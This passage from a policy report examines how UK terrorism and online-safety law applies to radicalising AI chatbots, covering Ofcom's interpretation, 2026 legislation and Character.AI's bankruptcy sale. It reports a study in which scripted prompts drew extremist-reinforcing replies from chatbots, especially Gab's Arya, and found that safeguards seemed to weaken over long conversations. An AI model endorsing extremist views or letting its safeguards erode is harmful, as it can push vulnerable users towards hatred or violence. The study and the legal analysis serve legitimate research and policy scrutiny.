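Focusing on users would be a larger change than Mott's remarks suggest. A user who only talks to al-Adna commits no terrorism offence, so the law would have to either leave such conversations legal or criminalise them. Criminalising them would intrude further on private thought and reading than an offence aimed at people who build the bots.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, casts doubt on the idea that the user matters most. With a grant from the government's AI Security Institute, the researchers put scripted prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants to ten chatbots and companion bots. The prompts simulated a user first meeting extremist ideas, then one whose beliefs were hardening, and finally one moving towards harmful action. The researchers coded about 1,800 replies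 and rated the risk of each from one to five.

The level of risk depended more on the system than on the prompt. Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. Among mainstream systems, about one reply in 30 was high-risk, and companion bots did worse than general-purpose ones. The mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. That is still low on the scale, but it suggests that safeguards may weaken as people keep talking. Only Claude, Anthropic's model, consistently calmed conversations down while recognising the wider signs of radicalisation.

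Dukić and colleagues found that some chatbots will reinforce extremist views, but they measured only the bots' replies, so the study does not show that anyone becomes more extreme as a result. They also did not test jihadist material of the kind Hall encountered. The riskier replies endorsed conspiracy theories more often than they directly incited violence, and much of this content would fall outside the terrorism offences even if a human had written it.

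The shortage of confirmed cases is not conclusive either. An earlier ICCT analysis pointed out that exchanges between a lone person and a chatbot are difficult to detect, and that keeping AI away from known terrorists would not prevent them. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, similarly treats AI as a radicalisation environment in its own right and questions whether it is still enough to watch for extremists who deliberately use it. However, police often examine an attacker's devices afterwards, as they did with Chail's messages. If chatbots were regularly turning people into terrorists, some of those investigations should have revealed it.

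If the danger is real, the results for Arya suggest that the people who design a system may deserve more attention than those who write a character's profile. Hall thought that removing a model's safeguards was too remote from terrorism to be a crime unless someone did it specifically to enable terrorist content. His proposed hatred offence might apply to a company like Gab if prosecutors could prove the chatbot's purpose, but Gab is American, so they might never bring it before a British court.

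## Making the service responsible: the regulator and the government

The company that runs a chatbot service is easier to find than the person who wrote a character's profile. It can also retrain the model, filter its replies and delete the character. Many people who oppose a new terrorism offence would therefore make the company responsible. Hall partly agreed, suggesting that online safety duties might apply to the supply of general-purpose models. He wrote that technology companies "cannot be relied on to police themselves", and that they have weaker financial reasons than car manufacturers to meet safety standards.

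The Online Safety Act already imposes duties of this kind. According to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), the Act's duties on illegal content have been in force since March 2025. Services must reduce the risk that people will use them for illegal activity, remove illegal content when it appears, and take proactive measures against "priority offences", which include terrorism. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to do this, or ask a court to order other businesses to block access to its service. Ofcom could therefore try to cut a foreign service off from British users, even though British police can do little about a foreign programmer.

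### Whether the Act covers a user-made character

The Act applies to search services and to "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter content that other users have generated or shared. Ten months after Hall's column, the regulator, Ofcom, explained in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) how these categories apply to chatbots. The letter followed the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. Ofcom had also learned that users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

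Ofcom wrote that a site is a user-to-user service if its users can create chatbots and make them available to others. Any text those chatbots produce is user-generated content, which the Act regulates in the same way as content written by a human. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* cites section 55(4)(a), which deals with content made by software or automated tools, as part of the legal basis. Character.AI fits Ofcom's description closely, because a user had made al-Adna there and left it open to the public.

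This largely answers the objection in Hall's column that the Act was designed for bots with pre-scripted replies. Ofcom did not treat it as relevant whether a person had written the words in advance. The law firm Wiggin reports that Ofcom has since repeated its view that AI-generated content shared by users falls under the Act, but a court could disagree with that interpretation.

Even on Ofcom's interpretation, the Act does not cover some chatbots. It excludes a companion that a person makes for private use, as Jaswant Singh Chail made Sarai, because other users cannot encounter what it generates. The Act also does not cover every chatbot that a company builds itself. Ofcom treats a chatbot as a search service if it searches more than one website or database, for example to give live results. But two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness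 Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act applied unevenly, and that a service was unregulated if its answers came only from its underlying model and its users could not share content.

### Who controls the bot

Even on a service that the Act covers, a chatbot's reply is terrorism content only if it amounts to one of the listed terrorism offences. Those offences generally require intention or recklessness, which a chatbot cannot have, so under section 192 the relevant mental state is that of the person "who may be assumed to control the bot". Hall accepted that, with the right assumptions, a reply could be terrorism content because the controller had intended to encourage terrorism or been reckless about it. But he objected that the Act does not define control.

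Al-Adna shows why a definition of control matters. If Character.AI assumed that the maker controlled the character, it might infer recklessness from a profile presenting a "senior leader of Islamic State", though less easily if the profile was an obvious joke. If it assumed that the person chatting controlled the character, it would probably find no offence, because asking a chatbot to support Islamic State is not a crime. The company might also be considered the controller, since it runs the model. But it said it trained its models to avoid such replies, so it would be hard to infer that it intended them.

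Ofcom's letter does not mention control, mental states or terrorism. It does offer a clue about who controls a bot, because a character's replies can be user-generated content only if a user generated them for another user to encounter. That user seems to be the character's maker, and a service could reasonably assume that the maker also controls the bot. But Ofcom did not draw this conclusion, and a maker who cannot predict a reply has only limited control over it.

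Hall also criticised Ofcom's draft guidance for treating bots as simple tools that post pre-programmed content. This part of his 2025 report may have been out of date when it appeared. He wrote that the results of Ofcom's consultations were still awaited, but Ofcom had planned to publish its final risk assessment guidance and codes of practice in December 2024, seven months earlier.

Section 192 does not remove Hall's more fundamental objection, that a gap in the terrorism offences could become a gap in the Act. It lets a service consider the state of mind of an assumed controller, but the other elements of an offence must still be present. Hall doubted, for example, that a chatbot's maker publishes what the chatbot later generates. A service that shared his doubt could conclude that a private reply from al-Adna was not terrorism content.

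In practice, a service may never get to that question. Hall suspected that companies would usually remove terrorist material for breaking some other rule, such as a ban on violent content. He thought moderators were unlikely to apply terrorism law accurately, because they would have to infer what someone intended and whether they had a defence. Character.AI already banned extremism in its terms of service, and could have deleted al-Adna under that ban without deciding whether anyone had committed a crime.

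Enforcing such rules is harder when a model writes a new reply each time. Some automated systems remove terrorist material by matching it against known examples, which would not work well for new text. Others try to classify new material, but Hall was unsure that they could do this accurately without a great deal of training and oversight. Staff cannot read everything either. Telegram had close to 900 million users in 2024 and about 50 full-time employees. Unlike a messaging service, a chatbot company runs the system that writes the replies, so it can try to stop a bad one before anyone sees it.

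Ofcom can also press a company to improve its procedures without proving that any particular post is criminal. In October 2026, Ofcom announced in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) that X had submitted its first quarterly report on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content. Similar reports from a chatbot company would reveal less if few users reported content.

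### A new offence as a signal to companies

Hall hoped a new offence would send a signal to technology companies, "either directly or through the Online Safety Act". Parliament could reinforce that signal by making the new crime a priority offence under the Act. Services must deal with illegal activity as well as illegal content, and a person who built a terrorist character on Character.AI would be using the service to commit the offence. The company would then have to reduce the risk of people doing this, whether or not the character's individual replies were illegal.

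A later report by Hall lends this some support. In 2024 the government banned Terrorgram, an online network of far-right extremists whose leaders were mainly in the United States. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, thought the ban's practical effect was probably limited to supporting allies and signalling to technology companies. He cited an assessment by Tech Against Terrorism that the ban was likely to make a "material impact" on whether companies took the group's material down. This was a prediction about a named group whose publications moderators could recognise. Moderators would have less to look for under an offence that depended on a chatbot's purpose.

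### The Home Secretary's reply

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, answered Hall's 2025 report on 11 December 2025. In *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025), she noted his "conclusion" that existing terrorism law, together with the Serious Crime Act 2007, is generally sufficient where generative AI "is intended to be used for terrorist purposes".

This is broader than Hall's conclusion. He had found the law adequate for dealing with AI used to help with attacks, but not for dealing with radicalisation by chatbot. There, he thought neither terrorism law nor the 2007 Act would be much use against the bot's maker. Yet a chatbot built to turn lonely people into terrorists is plainly intended for a terrorist purpose.

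Mahmood recognised "some practical challenges" in applying terrorism law to upstream actors, such as AI developers and data engineers. But the main difficulty Hall identified with chatbots was legal, and better investigation would not solve it. The letter's section on AI does not mention chatbots or radicalisation.

Mahmood wrote that her department was already considering how to legislate against the risks of generative AI as part of wider plans for AI law, and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in that work. She gave no timetable and did not promise to create an offence, though Hall had asked the government only to consider one.

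### What Parliament enacted in 2026

The government moved to regulate more chatbots mainly in response to harms other than terrorism. On 16 February 2026 it announced that it would bring AI chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), the announcement followed an Ofcom investigation into a chatbot that people had used to make sexualised images and child sexual abuse material.

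Ministers proposed a power to create the new duties later by regulations, instead of writing them into the Crime and Policing Bill, which was then before Parliament. Hanson and Levitt argued that this would let the government consult fully on new risks and then act quickly. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's online safety, wanted Parliament to act at once. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of the Lords debate on 18 March, she objected that the "very broad power is not matched by substance".

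Kidron proposed criminal offences covering chatbots, and the Lords voted for them that night. *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that companies would have had to assess and reduce their chatbots' risks, and that a breach could have led to five years in prison. Kidron was concerned mainly with chatbots that groom and coerce children, though the explanation of one amendment also mentioned national security. Under her proposal, unlike Hall's, a company could have committed an offence by supplying a chatbot without a proper risk assessment, even if it never intended the chatbot to cause harm.

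The offences did not become law. On 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 against insisting on Kidron's amendments (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). In that day's debate, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, said that the government shared Kidron's aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable method (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The government offered a progress report by the end of the year, which Kidron called "process not action".

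The Bill became law on 29 April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 248 added the government's power to the Online Safety Act as section 216A and came into force the same day, but it did not itself impose any duty on a chatbot company. In October 2026, Woodhouse still described the Online Safety Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have presented draft regulations by then.

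Ministers could use the power to extend the illegal content duties to any internet service capable of generating AI content, including services based abroad, and to allow Ofcom to fine companies that broke the rules. They could also amend any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot. That would let them answer one of Hall's objections by defining who controls a chatbot, or by replacing the control test for AI services.

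His objection about the gap in terrorism law is harder to meet this way. Section 216A uses the existing Act's definition of terrorism content, so bringing every chatbot under the duties would not automatically make more of their replies illegal. Ministers can amend the Act's definitions, but only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services in priority offences. This power probably would not let them ban replies that break no criminal law, and it does not let them create a new terrorism offence.

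A second Act passed that April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, also gave ministers powers they have yet to use fully. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, expected in its briefing *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* that the government would use both Acts to strengthen AI regulation, especially to protect children. Neither debate was mainly about terrorist chatbots recruiting adults.

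In 2026 Parliament created offences aimed at AI tools, but not the tools Hall had discussed. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the two offences cover tools that generate intimate images and tools that generate child sexual abuse material, and apply to companies as well as individuals. Neither covers a chatbot that recruits for a terrorist group or stirs up hatred.

Another change could make companies easier to prosecute if Parliament ever adds such an offence. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, an organisation is guilty of a crime that a senior manager commits while acting within the authority of their role. If a senior manager deliberately had a terrorist chatbot built, the company could be convicted too. The section excludes some crimes that take place wholly abroad. The manager must also have committed an offence, which is the element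 Hall considers missing in the case of chatbots.

### Hall's April 2026 report

The government published Hall's next annual report on the day the Crime and Policing Bill became law. AI was the theme of the 2025 report, but the summary of the new one does not mention it. Hall wrote that his final annual report would cover the digital dimensions of terrorism, because "slow law lags behind fast tech".

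Hall also warned that Parliament might come to treat exceptional measures against terrorism as normal and find them hard to reverse. Offences that apply before an attack are unusual, and he noted that the government was adapting one of them for use against organised immigration crime. In his 2024 speech on AI, he had urged lawmakers to be ready to act quickly against early-stage behaviour. The two views are compatible, but the later warning strengthens the case for defining a chatbot offence narrowly.

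The government promised a formal answer to the April report "in due course", according to the Home Office's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026). No answer appears to have followed, although Mahmood replied to the previous report within five months. Hall's term ended in November, so his successor will have to pursue any outstanding recommendations.

### The sale of Character.AI

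Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI and would have to carry out these duties, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, website, apps and AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the bid was in cash, that the deal covered 21 million user accounts, and that a court hearing was still to come in December.

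The Online Safety Act places its duties on whoever provides the service. Once the sale is complete, the new operator would have to assess the risk of terrorist characters and remove illegal ones, even though it did not build the platform or host al-Adna in 2024. A Disney company is paying $20 million for other assets, including a licence to use some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The licence would not make Disney responsible for the characters on the site, but Disney could have duties of its own if it used the technology to run a similar service.

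The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. However, Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract for bidders offered the assets "as-is" and left out all nine conditions that American states had sought for users' data. Those conditions concerned privacy, and the contract could not remove the buyer's duties under British law. But a buyer that takes over millions of accounts and a large library of user-made characters will need moderators and working safeguards to meet its duties, and Ofcom may have to establish who is in charge before it can enforce those duties.
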